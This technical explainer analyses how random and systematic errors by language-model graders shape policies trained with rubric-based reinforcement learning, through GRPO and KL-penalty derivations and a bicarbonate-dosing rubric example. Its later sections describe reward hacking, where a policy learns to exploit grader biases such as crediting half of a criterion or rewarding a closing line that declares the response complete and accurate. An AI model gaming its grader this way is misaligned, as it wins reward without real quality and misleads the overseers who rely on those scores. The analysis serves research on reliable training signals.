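# How random and systematic grader errors affect policies trained by reinforcement learning

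## How a grader's verdicts become a training signal

Reinforcement learning on rubrics trains language models for tasks in which no program can check the answer, such as medical advice or scientific explanation. The model being trained, called the policy, writes several responses to a prompt. A grader, usually another language model, compares each response with a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria for a good response. The grader gives a verdict of "met" or "not met" on each criterion. The weighted verdicts add up to a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-reward responses more likely and low-reward responses less likely.

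The method extends reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program compares a final answer with an answer key or runs the policy's code against tests. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes that older setting as a rubric with one criterion of weight 1. Both programs and language models make grading mistakes. A string-matching program can reject "0.5" when the key has "1/2", an example from *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of such errors. A language model can overlook half of what a criterion requires. A common claim is that training tolerates random grader errors and amplifies systematic ones. Testing that claim requires tracing how a single verdict changes the policy's parameters.

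### From verdicts to a reward

One prompt from the medical training set of Gunjal and colleagues concerns a man of 65 kg whose blood is dangerously acidic, with a base deficit of 40 milliequivalents per litre (mEq/L). How much sodium bicarbonate should he receive in the first four hours? The textbook formula gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because rapid correction is risky. A language model turned that reference answer into seven criteria. Suppose the policy responds with correct arithmetic, cites the patient's blood values, and advises giving all 780 mEq. A faultless grader would return these verdicts:

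| Criterion (abridged) | Weight | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula base deficit × weight × 0.3 | 5 | met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | 5 | not met |
| Explains that a partial correction comes first | 4 | not met |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq, then notes the adjusted, safer dose | 3 | not met |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values accurately | 3 | met |
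| Interprets the base deficit as severe acidosis | 2 | not met |
| Does not mention the risk of rapid overcorrection | −1 | met |

The last criterion has a negative weight because it describes a fault. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a formula that covers both signs. With $w_k$ for the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ equal to 1 if the grader's verdict is "met" and 0 otherwise, the reward is

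$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}.$$

The response earns 5 + 3 points out of 23, a reward of 0.35. When every weight is positive, the formula reduces to the one used by Gunjal and colleagues, who needed no second sum because they phrased their pitfall criteria positively ("the response avoids misinformation").

A wrong verdict changes the reward by exactly the weight of its criterion, as *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) points out. Wrongly crediting the 150 mEq recommendation would add 5/23 (0.22) to the reward, and wrongly crediting the criterion on calculation steps would add 3/23 (0.13). The weights in this rubric allow 24 different rewards, whereas a right-or-wrong checker allows two.

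Graders reach their verdicts in different ways. Mahmoud and colleagues put the whole rubric into one request, and the grader returns an explanation and a true-or-false value for each criterion. They instruct it to answer "true" only if every part of a criterion with several parts holds. Gunjal and colleagues also trained policies with a grader that reads the rubric and returns a single rating from 1 to 10. That grader gives no verdicts on individual criteria, so an error can appear only as a wrong rating.

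### From rewards to an update

Most of this work uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The policy writes a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt; $G$ was 64 in that paper and is 16 in both rubric studies above. The grader scores each response, and the algorithm converts the scores into advantages:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

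The advantage measures how much better response $i$ scored than the other responses to its prompt. The update raises the probability of the response if its advantage is positive and lowers it if negative. Neither the advantage calculation nor the update depends on where the reward came from. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes rubrics as a drop-in replacement for rewards in this family of algorithms, and *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) runs tasks with and without exact checks through the same loop.

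Only reward differences within the group affect the advantages. If a grader scores all sixteen responses 0.1 too high, the mean also rises by 0.1 and the advantages don't change. If all sixteen receive the same reward, the advantages are zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update, "however many of those rollouts [sampled responses] were wrong" (*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, 2026).

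GRPO also gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response the same advantage. The training signal therefore doesn't show which criterion earned the reward or which sentence satisfied it. If the grader wrongly credits the dosing advice, training makes the whole response more likely, including its arithmetic, tone and length.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts on which the rewards barely differ, as Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, subtracts the mean but doesn't divide. The division can also magnify small grader errors. Suppose four responses all deserve 0.6, and the grader wrongly adds 0.05 to one of them. With only the mean subtracted, that response has an advantage of about 0.04. With the division, its advantage is 1.73, and it would be the same if the error were 0.01 or 0.4.

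The full objective, which the update tries to raise, is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\right].$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of response $i$ under the current policy $\pi_\theta$, divided by its probability under the slightly older policy that generated it. Clipping removes the incentive to push this ratio beyond a narrow band around 1, which limits how much one batch of verdicts, correct or not, can change the policy.

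The last term is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the trained policy's output distribution has moved from that of a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before training:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

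The distance between the trained policy and the reference policy is zero when both assign the same probabilities to every response $y$ to a prompt $x$. It grows as the trained policy favours responses that the reference policy would rarely produce. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalises this distance. *DeepSeekMath* uses 0.04, and Mahmoud and colleagues use 0.01.

Liu and colleagues set the penalty to zero. They reason that it protects against the errors of a reward model, a network trained to predict human preferences, which is accurate only on text similar to its training data. A rule that compares final answers does not have this weakness. A language model grading with a rubric is somewhere between the two, so the case for dropping the penalty depends on how accurately the model grades responses unlike those of the starting policy.

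### Proxy reward, gold reward and the two directions of error

The reward in these formulas is a proxy reward. It comes from the training grader, so training improves the policy only by that grader's standard. To find out whether the policy has really improved, researchers give the same responses a second score, the gold reward, using a standard that they treat as true and keep out of training. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) train on sums of decimal numbers, where a program can compute the right answer, so their gold reward is exact.

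Rubrics rarely allow that. Mahmoud and colleagues use three strong models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) and count a criterion as met only if all three agree. They reasonably call the panel a stronger reference rather than ground truth, since its members score between 79.4 and 81.3 against human experts on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. Their gold reward uses the same rubric as the proxy, so the gap between the two isolates the grader's mistakes. A fault that the rubric doesn't cover, such as an invented citation, lowers neither reward.

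A grader can depart from the gold standard in two ways. It makes a false positive when it gives credit for a criterion that the response fails, and a false negative when it denies credit for one that the response passes. The false-positive rate is usually defined as the share of failing cases that receive credit, and the false-negative rate as the share of passing cases that do not. Youden's J, which the theory of random errors uses, is 1 minus the sum of these two rates.

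Published tables do not always follow this convention. Mahmoud and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini, grading medical rubrics, had 82.9% agreement with the panel, 10.3% false positives and 6.8% false negatives. These figures add up to 100%, so they are shares of all verdicts. If one criterion in three were truly met, the conditional rates would be about 15% for false positives and 20% for false negatives. The grader would then be more likely to misjudge a met criterion than an unmet one, even though false positives are more common overall.

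### Errors that repeat and errors that do not

Two graders that err equally often can differ in what their errors depend on. Egashira and colleagues call an error random if its chance depends only on whether the response is truly right or wrong, and systematic if it depends on the prompt or on the response itself, such as on a keyword. Under this definition, the rates of random errors on right and on wrong responses stay constant throughout training, while the rates of systematic errors can change because the policy's outputs change.

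A language model grader can also pass a response once and fail it the next time, because its outputs are sampled. Suppose a response to the bicarbonate question says "start low and reassess". It is unclear whether this explains that a partial correction comes first, so a grader might credit it in three gradings out of five. Chance then determines whether the verdict is wrong at each grading.

*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) measured how often a grader changes its verdict when it judges the same rubric item repeatedly. GPT-5 judged each item five times, and its verdicts differed on 2% of items when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written the rubric and on 9% when the smaller Qwen3-32B had. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, five repeats over 510 rubric judgments were unanimous on 99.2% of items.

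Comparisons between two whole responses are less stable. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that two small OpenAI models changed their preference about 14% of the time on average. The rate varied widely between questions, with medians of 4% and 6% and single questions at 46% and 56%. Errors that change from one grading to the next are therefore not necessarily random in the strict sense, since they are more common in borderline cases.

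*Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, still checks whether current models' verdicts change when they grade the same work again. It had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each grade the same 52 submissions four times. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, accounted for 38% to 100% of the variance between repeats, depending on the model. How harshly each model graded hardly changed with the temperature.

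A grader can repeat a wrong verdict, so *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) measures a grader's agreement with itself separately from its agreement with people. Suppose one response applies the bicarbonate formula correctly and the grader marks the formula criterion "not met" on every regrading, yet it credits other responses that present the formula in the same way. This is an idiosyncratic fixed error, which is specific to that response and does not carry over to the next one the policy writes. Taking the majority of five gradings removes many redrawn errors but not this one.

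A systematic error does carry over into the training signal. The criterion on calculation steps requires both the working that leads to 780 mEq and a note on the adjusted, safer dose. A grader that credits the working alone will credit every response that stops at 780. Mahmoud and colleagues call this pattern "missing conjunct". Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Here the trigger is omitting the note, which a policy can easily do.

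Other systematic errors offer no such reward. Suppose the grader marks the dosing criterion as unmet whenever a response writes "150 mmol", which for bicarbonate is the same amount as 150 mEq. The policy can avoid the penalty by changing the unit, but it gains no undeserved credit. If the error depends on the prompt, for example because the grader misunderstands one particular question, the policy cannot avoid it because it does not choose its prompts.

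### One false credit in a group of four

Take a rubric with five criteria of equal weight and four responses, A to D, that truly meet two, three, three and four of them. The grader wrongly credits A with one more. With advantages in the Dr. GRPO form, reward minus group mean, the group changes as follows:

| Response | True score | Correct advantage | Score given | Resulting advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
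| A | 0.4 | −0.20 | 0.6 | −0.05 |
| B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.05 |
| C | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.05 |
| D | 0.8 | +0.20 | 0.8 | +0.15 |

The false credit raises the mean from 0.60 to 0.65. The update now pushes down the probability of response A, the worst of the four, only a quarter as strongly as it should. It also makes B and C less likely, although the grader judged both correctly and the update should have left them alone. The upward push on D shrinks by a quarter. In general, an error of size $\delta$ moves the advantage of its own response by $\delta(1-1/G)$ and that of every other response by $\delta/G$ in the opposite direction. In a group of sixteen, the same false credit would lower the advantage of each other response by only 0.0125.

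The even shift of 0.05 occurs only when advantages are not divided by the standard deviation. The original GRPO formula includes this division, so the correct advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41, and the false credit changes them to −0.58 for A, B and C and +1.73 for D. Because the error narrows the spread of the rewards, D, the best response, is reinforced more strongly than it would be with a faultless grader.

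Neither formula gives less weight to a doubtful verdict, and *DeepSeekMath* notes that such algorithms fully trust the reward signal. In the medical runs of Mahmoud and colleagues, the policy went through 12,519 prompts five times and wrote 16 responses to each prompt on every pass, for a total of about 62,600 groups and a million graded responses. Over that many steps, some grader errors cancel out while others accumulate.

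## Theory of errors that do not depend on the response

A policy cannot learn to trigger random errors, because their rates do not depend on the response's wording, length or format. A short calculation of their average effect on training is the main theoretical support for the claim that training tolerates noise, and it shows which conditions the claim requires.

### How random errors shrink the learning signal

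Take a grader that gives each response a reward of 1 or 0. Let $r^*$ be the reward that a response deserves and $\tilde r$ the reward that it receives. With FPR and FNR for the false-positive and false-negative rates, the average reward is FPR for a wrong response and 1 − FNR for a right one. A single formula covers both cases:

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \mathrm{FPR} + J\,r^*, \qquad J = 1-\mathrm{FPR}-\mathrm{FNR}.$$

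The factor $J$ is Youden's J, which the statistician William Youden proposed in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests. It is the rate at which right responses receive credit minus the rate at which wrong responses do. A grader that passes everything is 90% accurate if 90% of the responses are right, but its J is 0. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou, 2025) estimated the error rates of three reward models. These estimates give a J of 0.59 and 0.46 for two models on school mathematics, and 0.24 for a third on programming problems.

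The constant FPR drops out when GRPO subtracts the group mean:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\tilde r_i - \mathrm{mean}(\tilde r)\big] = J\,\big(r_i^* - \mathrm{mean}(r^*)\big).$$

Suppose four responses in a group of sixteen are right, the false-positive rate is 10% and the false-negative rate is 30%, so J is 0.6. On average, the grader credits 2.8 of the four right responses and 1.2 of the twelve wrong ones, so three in ten credited responses are wrong. The average advantage is +0.45 for a right response and −0.15 for a wrong one, compared with +0.75 and −0.25 under a perfect grader. Both averages keep their sign but shrink to 60% of their size.

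Gupta and Joshi point out that this scaling is exact only for methods, such as Dr. GRPO, that do not divide advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards. With the division, the average gap between the advantages of right and wrong responses is $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues show that this gap never exceeds the one a clean grader would produce.

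### A law of motion for wrong responses

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use this gap to predict the course of a whole training run. They follow one prompt and track $p$, the probability that the policy answers it wrongly. With $\eta$ for the learning rate, their equation for the change in $p$ is

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

Here $\sigma(p)=\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, and $q = 1-\mathrm{FNR}-Jp$ is the share of responses that receive credit. The product $p(1-p)$ enters once because an update depends on the contrast between right and wrong responses, which is small when nearly all responses to a prompt are right or nearly all are wrong. It enters again because the update acts on logits, the scores from which a model computes its probabilities, and changing a logit barely moves a probability that is already close to 0 or 1. With an error-free grader,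 learning is therefore fastest on prompts that the policy gets right half the time.

The sign of J determines the direction of training. If J is positive, $p$ falls towards 0 and the policy learns. If J is zero, right and wrong responses receive credit equally often, so the average update is zero and only sampling noise moves the policy. If J is negative, wrong responses receive credit more often than right ones, and $p$ rises towards 1. Reversing every verdict of such a grader would make J positive, and the policy would then learn.

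When J is positive, noise changes the speed of learning but not the final outcome, a result Rad and colleagues call "rate, not fate". The error rates enter the equation only through the factor $J/\sigma(p)$, which is then also positive. The share of wrong responses therefore converges to 0 from any starting point strictly between 0 and 1, as it would with a clean grader.

The loss of speed is larger than the paper suggests. Rad and colleagues give the example that a grader with J = 0.5 needs about twice as many steps. Dividing their noisy equation by their clean one gives a relative speed of $J\sqrt{p(1-p)}/\sigma(p)$. With equal false-positive and false-negative rates, this is one half only when half the responses are wrong, and it falls as the policy improves. Integrating both equations from $p$ = 50%, with a quarter of all verdicts flipped at random, gives these training times in units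 of $1/\eta$:

| Wrong responses fall from 50% to | Clean grader | J = 0.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 | 12.7 | 2.4 |
| 1% | 19.7 | 96 | 4.9 |
| 0.1% | 63 | 881 | 14 |

When nearly every response is right, a clean grader gives nearly equal rewards, and dividing by their small standard deviation amplifies the remaining signal. False negatives keep the rewards spread out, so the noisy run loses this amplification. Late in training, its share of wrong responses falls in proportion to $1/t$, compared with $1/t^2$ for the clean run. Both runs converge to the same accuracy, but the noisy run is less accurate after a fixed number of steps. When the clean run in the table reaches 1% wrong responses, the noisy run still has about 6%.

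Two graders with the same J can also lead to different learning speeds. Suppose J is 0.3, either because the grader rejects 70% of right responses or because it accepts 70% of wrong ones. When 87% of responses are wrong, the equation predicts that learning is more than twice as fast with the false negatives, because few responses receive credit and the standard deviation of the rewards is therefore small. Once most responses are right, learning is faster with the false positives. This fits the paper's experiments on code, where about 13% of responses were correct at the start and false positives did more harm than false negatives.

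Rad and colleagues extend the equation to prompts with several right and several wrong ways of answering, which they call reasoning modes. J still determines whether the total probability of the wrong modes shrinks or grows. With or without noise, training concentrates on the right mode that was most probable at the start, and the other right modes disappear. The remaining wrong responses spread more evenly over the wrong modes, which slows the decline of wrong responses.

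### What the model assumes

The result rests on several assumptions:

- The error rates depend only on whether a response is right or wrong. They may change during training, in which case the current J sets the current direction.
- Each prompt evolves separately. In a real policy all prompts share the same parameters, so an update on one also affects others.
- The policy already answers the prompt correctly some of the time. If $p$ is exactly 1, the grader has no right responses to reinforce and $p$ never changes.
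- The steps are small, and the groups are large enough for averages to describe the update. Clipping then has no effect to a first approximation.
- Training has no KL penalty and no time limit.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) finds that methods that assume uniform error rates bring no significant improvement when errors depend on the question. For example, a prompt can have a wrong answer key. The grader then rejects every right response to that prompt and accepts those that match the wrong key, so J is negative for that prompt even if J averaged over all prompts is 0.6. The equation predicts that the policy gets worse on that prompt while it improves on most of the others.

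Because each group contains a finite number of responses, updates vary randomly around their average. Rad and colleagues compare this variation to genetic drift, the random change in gene frequencies in a small population. It shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the group size. Random errors can cause updates where an error-free grader would cause none. If all sixteen responses to a hard prompt are wrong and the false-positive rate is 10%, there is an 81% chance that at least one is marked correct. If exactly one is, its advantage is 0.94 after subtracting the mean and 3.9 after also dividing by the standard deviation. Each such update changes the policy, although the updates cancel on average because every wrong response is equally likely to be marked correct.

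*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) generalizes this point by writing each reward as true quality plus noise. Dividing by the standard deviation helps when rewards are reliable and hurts when they are noisy and close together. In its experiments, dropping the division improved both quality and diversity under a learned reward model but made little difference on mathematics with exact binary rewards.

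### What a KL penalty changes

A KL penalty changes the destination as well as the speed. Training settles where the pull towards the reference policy balances the reward, and noise weakens only the reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives the policy that maximises average reward minus the penalty:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

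The optimal policy is the starting policy with each response reweighted according to its reward, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the same formula applies whether the reward comes from human preferences or from a program that checks answers.

This optimum depends only on each response's average reward, so $\mathrm{FPR} + J r^*$ can replace $r$, where $r^*$ is the true reward. The false-positive rate multiplies every response's weight by the same factor, $\exp(\mathrm{FPR}/\beta)$, which cancels in the normalization by $Z$ and leaves a weight of $\exp(J r^*/\beta)$. A noisy grader therefore leads to the same optimum as a clean grader with a penalty coefficient of $\beta/J$. For example, when $J = 0.6$, a coefficient of 0.25 with the noisy grader is equivalent to about 0.42 with a clean one.

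Suppose the starting policy answers a prompt correctly 20% of the time (odds of 1 to 4) and $\beta$ is 0.25. Training with a clean grader multiplies the odds by $e^{4}$, or about 55, which raises them to 13.6 to 1, so the policy is correct 93% of the time. With J = 0.6, the multiplier is $e^{2.4}$, or about 11, and the policy is correct only 73% of the time. More training would not close this gap, because the policy that maximizes the noisy objective is correct 73% of the time.

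The size of the loss depends on $\beta$. The table gives the optimal share of correct responses for the same prompt, before any division by the standard deviation, at $\beta$ = 0.25 and at the 0.04 that *DeepSeekMath* uses:

| J | β = 0.25 | β = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | over 99.9% |
| 0.6 | 73% | over 99.9% |
| 0.3 | 45% | 99.8% |
| 0.1 | 27% | 75% |
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| −0.2 | 10% | 0.2% |

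With a weak penalty, moderate noise barely lowers accuracy on this prompt, and accuracy changes sharply around J = 0. A stronger penalty makes the change more gradual, so every decrease in J lowers accuracy. Noise lowers accuracy more on prompts that the policy rarely solves. If the policy starts with one correct response in a million, even with $\beta$ = 0.04 the optimal policy is only about 77% accurate at J = 0.6, compared with nearly 100% under a clean grader.

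El Mansouri and colleagues analyze the version of GRPO that does divide by the standard deviation. They derive a formula for the share of correct responses after each round of training and prove that this share settles at a strictly lower value under noise, though still above the starting policy's share as long as J is positive. The loss can be small. In the worked case with $\beta$ = 0.25, false-positive and false-negative rates of 20% each also give J = 0.6, and the share settles at about 99% under their formula, compared with almost 100% with a clean grader. The standard deviation of a binary reward is at most 0.5, so dividing by it at least doubles the reward relative to the penalty.

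Rad and colleagues find the same pattern when they add a penalty to their equation. The share of wrong responses settles below its starting value if J is positive, at that value if J is zero, and above it if J is negative. Even a very small penalty prevents a misleading grader from driving accuracy to zero, but a penalty of any size still won't let such a grader raise accuracy. They left the penalty out of their code experiments, and *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) set its coefficient to zero in its GRPO runs, so neither set of results includes the loss of accuracy that a penalty causes.

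### From one verdict to a rubric

A rubric reward averages several verdicts, which can reduce the noise. *Rubric-Grounded RL* shows that if the errors on different criteria are independent and have the same variance, the variance of the reward noise is the variance for one criterion divided by an effective number of criteria, $(\sum w_k)^2/\sum w_k^2$. With equal weights, this is the number of criteria. If a binary verdict has a 10% chance of being flipped, its noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.1\times 0.9}$ = 0.3. Ten equally weighted criteria reduce this to 0.3/√10, or about 0.095. The seven criteria of the bicarbonate rubric have unequal weights and are equivalent to about six equally weighted ones, so the same flip rate would give about 0.12.

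Averaging ten criteria in a rubric gives a less noisy reward than a single right-or-wrong verdict, but each criterion is also worth less, so two responses are not always easier to rank. If two responses differ on one criterion out of ten, their true rewards differ by 0.1. Flipping each verdict with 10% probability (J = 0.8) reduces the expected difference to 0.08, with a standard deviation of 0.13. A single verdict with the same error rate would separate a right response from a wrong one by 0.8 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.42. The rubric has the higher signal-to-noise ratio only if the responses differ in the same direction on at least four of the ten criteria.

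The errors may not be independent either. A grader that receives the whole rubric in one request, like the one Mahmoud and colleagues used, can misread a passage and get several criteria wrong at once. If the errors on any two criteria had a correlation of 0.3, the noise over ten criteria would be 0.18, nearly twice what it would be with independent errors.

The published theory gives a grader one J, but a rubric grader can have a different J for every criterion. The following extension is an original derivation from the formulas above, not a published result, and its error rates are illustrative. With positive weights $w_k$, and with $r_k^*$ equal to 1 if the response truly meets criterion $k$, the expected reward is

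$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \text{constant} + \frac{\sum_k w_k\,J_k\,r_k^*}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

Subtracting the group mean again removes the constant, but each criterion's weight is still multiplied by its own J. If a rubric has two equally weighted criteria, and the grader's J is 0.9 on one and 0.4 on the other, their effective weights become 69% and 31% of the total. The errors are random on each criterion, but together they shift the reward towards the criterion that the grader judges more reliably.

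The shift can reverse the intended order of importance. The bicarbonate rubric gives a weight of 4 to explaining that a partial correction comes first and a weight of 3 to using the patient's blood values accurately. The numbers could plausibly be easier to check than the explanation. If the grader's J were 0.9 for the numbers and 0.4 for the explanation, the effective weights would be 2.7 and 1.6. A response with accurate numbers but no explanation would then score higher on average than one with the explanation but inaccurate numbers, although the rubric ranks the second response higher.

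Without a KL penalty, this changes the final policy only if the criteria compete. If one response can meet all of them and every J is positive, that response still has the highest expected reward, and noise affects only how quickly the policy learns each criterion. If meeting one criterion makes another harder to meet, as is often the case with thoroughness and brevity, the effective weights determine which one takes priority. With a KL penalty, the final policy changes even if the criteria do not compete. Suppose the starting policy meets each of the two equally weighted criteria 20% of the time, independently of the other, and $\beta$ = 0.125. After training with a clean grader, the policy would meet each criterion 93% of the time. With the noisy grader, the rates are 90% for the criterion with J = 0.9 and 55% for the one with J = 0.4.

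*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes a related imbalance that can occur even when every verdict is correct. A grader may correctly score responses that meet a criterion above those that don't, but by a larger margin for some criteria than for others. Criteria with equal weights then contribute unequally to the reward.

A test in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) supports the distinction between even and uneven noise. The test corrupted a grader's verdicts on either all criteria or only some, and measured how closely the resulting advantages matched those from the uncorrupted verdicts. It compared a plain criterion score with a reward based on item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how well each question separates strong candidates from weak ones. At a corruption level of 20%, with errors in both directions, the item response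 reward was 0.8 points worse than the plain score when the errors fell on all criteria and 5.1 points better when they fell on a fixed 30% of the criteria. The test did not measure how much a trained policy would gain.

Some algorithms standardise each criterion's verdicts within the group before adding them up. *RVPO* (2026) notes that this step cancels any rubric weights applied beforehand. It does not cancel differences in J. If half the responses meet each of the two criteria and the errors are symmetric, the ratio of the standardised signals is still 0.9 to 0.4.

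Dividing each weight by its criterion's J would restore the intended balance. El Mansouri and colleagues and *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) similarly use estimated error rates to correct a single verdict. Dividing by J would require separate error rates for every criterion, and rubrics like the bicarbonate one, which are written for a single prompt, yield few verdicts for estimating them. It would also multiply the noise on the criterion with J = 0.4 by 2.5.

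## Theory of errors that depend on the response

If a grader's error depends on wording, length or format, the policy can change its own error rate by writing differently. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) models this problem with a corruption function, which converts the true reward of each state into the reward that the learner observes and can differ from state to state. One of the paper's examples is a program that learned to play a boat-racing game by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, which earned a high score but lost every race. Ordinary noise is an easier problem because noisy rewards are still right on average.

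Everitt and colleagues prove that no learner can do well without some assumption about how the observed rewards are corrupted. For every true reward function, there is another that reverses which states are good and bad, and some corruption function makes the observed rewards identical under both. A learner can't tell the two apart, so it does badly under at least one. The problem remains even if only a few states are corrupted, because the learner sees a state's reward only by visiting that state, so nothing contradicts an inflated reward. Predictions about a biased grader therefore need an assumption about how its errors relate to true quality.

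### How bias accumulates

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a grader's score for a response $y$ as a sum of three terms:

$$\tilde r(y) = r^*(y) + b(y) + \xi.$$

Here $r^*$ is the true reward and $b$ is the bias, the average error on that response. The noise $\xi$ changes with every grading and averages zero for each response. In a simple model of policy-gradient training, the logarithm of each response's probability grows at a rate equal to its average advantage:

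$$\frac{d}{dt}\log \pi(y) = r^*(y)+b(y)-\mathbb{E}_\pi[r^*+b].$$

Time $t$ includes the learning rate. Multiplying by $\pi(y)$ and by any property $h(y)$ of the response, then summing over responses, gives the rate at which the average of that property changes:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\mathbb{E}[h] = \mathrm{Cov}(h,\ r^*+b).$$

George Price published an equation of this form in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes gene frequencies, and *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies it to language models. For the bias and the true reward, it gives

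$$\frac{d}{dt}\mathbb{E}[b] = \mathrm{Var}(b)+\mathrm{Cov}(b,r^*), \qquad \frac{d}{dt}\mathbb{E}[r^*] = \mathrm{Var}(r^*)+\mathrm{Cov}(b,r^*).$$

The average bias in the policy's rewards grows at a rate equal to the covariance between the bias and the total reward. The noise is uncorrelated with every property of the response, so it contributes nothing on average, although it makes individual updates more erratic. Random errors fit the same equations, with a bias of $\mathrm{FPR}-(1-J)\,r^*$. The true reward then grows at a rate of $J\,\mathrm{Var}(r^*)$, which is the shrunken learning signal derived earlier.

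Because $\mathrm{Var}(b)$ is positive, bias accumulates unless it mostly favours bad responses. True quality can still rise as bias accumulates. It falls only if $\mathrm{Cov}(b,r^*)$ is below $-\mathrm{Var}(r^*)$. Since a correlation cannot be below −1, this requires the bias to vary more across the policy's responses than true quality does. Suppose half the responses deserve 0.8 and half deserve 0.4, and the grader adds 0.5 to the worse half. The worse responses then score 0.9, so training favours them and true quality falls. If the grader added 0.3 instead, they would score 0.7, and true quality would still improve, but more slowly.

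As the policy improves, its responses may become more alike in quality. $\mathrm{Var}(r^*)$ then shrinks, and a bias that was harmless early in the run can start to lower quality. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) similarly finds that its condition for reward to rise while correctness falls can hold at one point in a run and fail at another.

If the bias favours good responses, the covariance is positive and true quality rises faster than under a perfect grader. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) gives the example of a grader that scores mediocre responses too low, which can steer the policy away from them and towards better ones. The benefit depends on which responses the starting policy tends to write.

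### How quickly a biased feature spreads

Suppose a grader gives an undeserved bonus $\delta$ to any response that ends by declaring itself complete and accurate. Let $s$ be the share of responses with this closing line, and $d$ the difference in average true quality between responses with and without it. The covariance equation becomes

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = s(1-s)(\delta + d).$$

The feature spreads faster when it is already common. With a bonus of 0.2 and no link to quality, it grows 25 times as fast at a share of 50% as at 1%. It also spreads faster when it accompanies good answers. The total advantage is 0.3 if responses with the closing line are truly better by 0.1, but only 0.1 if they are worse by 0.1, which makes growth a third as fast. If they are worse by more than 0.2, the line becomes rarer despite its bonus. Egashira and colleagues estimate this link to quality as a conditional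 advantage, and Wang and colleagues estimate it as an odds ratio.

Even without a bonus, $d$ alone can make a feature spread. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* studies such untargeted traits. An increase in a phrase's frequency during training therefore does not prove that the grader favours it.

If the policy never produces the feature, $s$ is zero and the feature cannot spread. In practice, the same is true of very rare features, because a run is unlikely to sample them. A run that grades a million responses has about a 0.1% chance of sampling a feature that occurs once in a billion responses. When a feature is expected to appear only about once in a run, whether it appears at all depends on chance, so two runs with the same grader can end differently.

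The simple model understates how much starting frequency matters. It describes a natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by the change in the policy's outputs. Ordinary policy gradients adjust logits, as in the equation of Rad and colleagues, and this adds a second factor of $s(1-s)$. In the simple model, a feature that starts at 1% of responses takes twice as long to reach half of them as one that starts at 10%. With the second factor, it takes eight times as long, and a feature that starts at 0.01% takes about 750 times as long as one that starts at 10%.

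Neither calculation accounts for how learning from one prompt changes a network's responses to others. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports that this effect can both reduce and increase the exploitation of grader errors.

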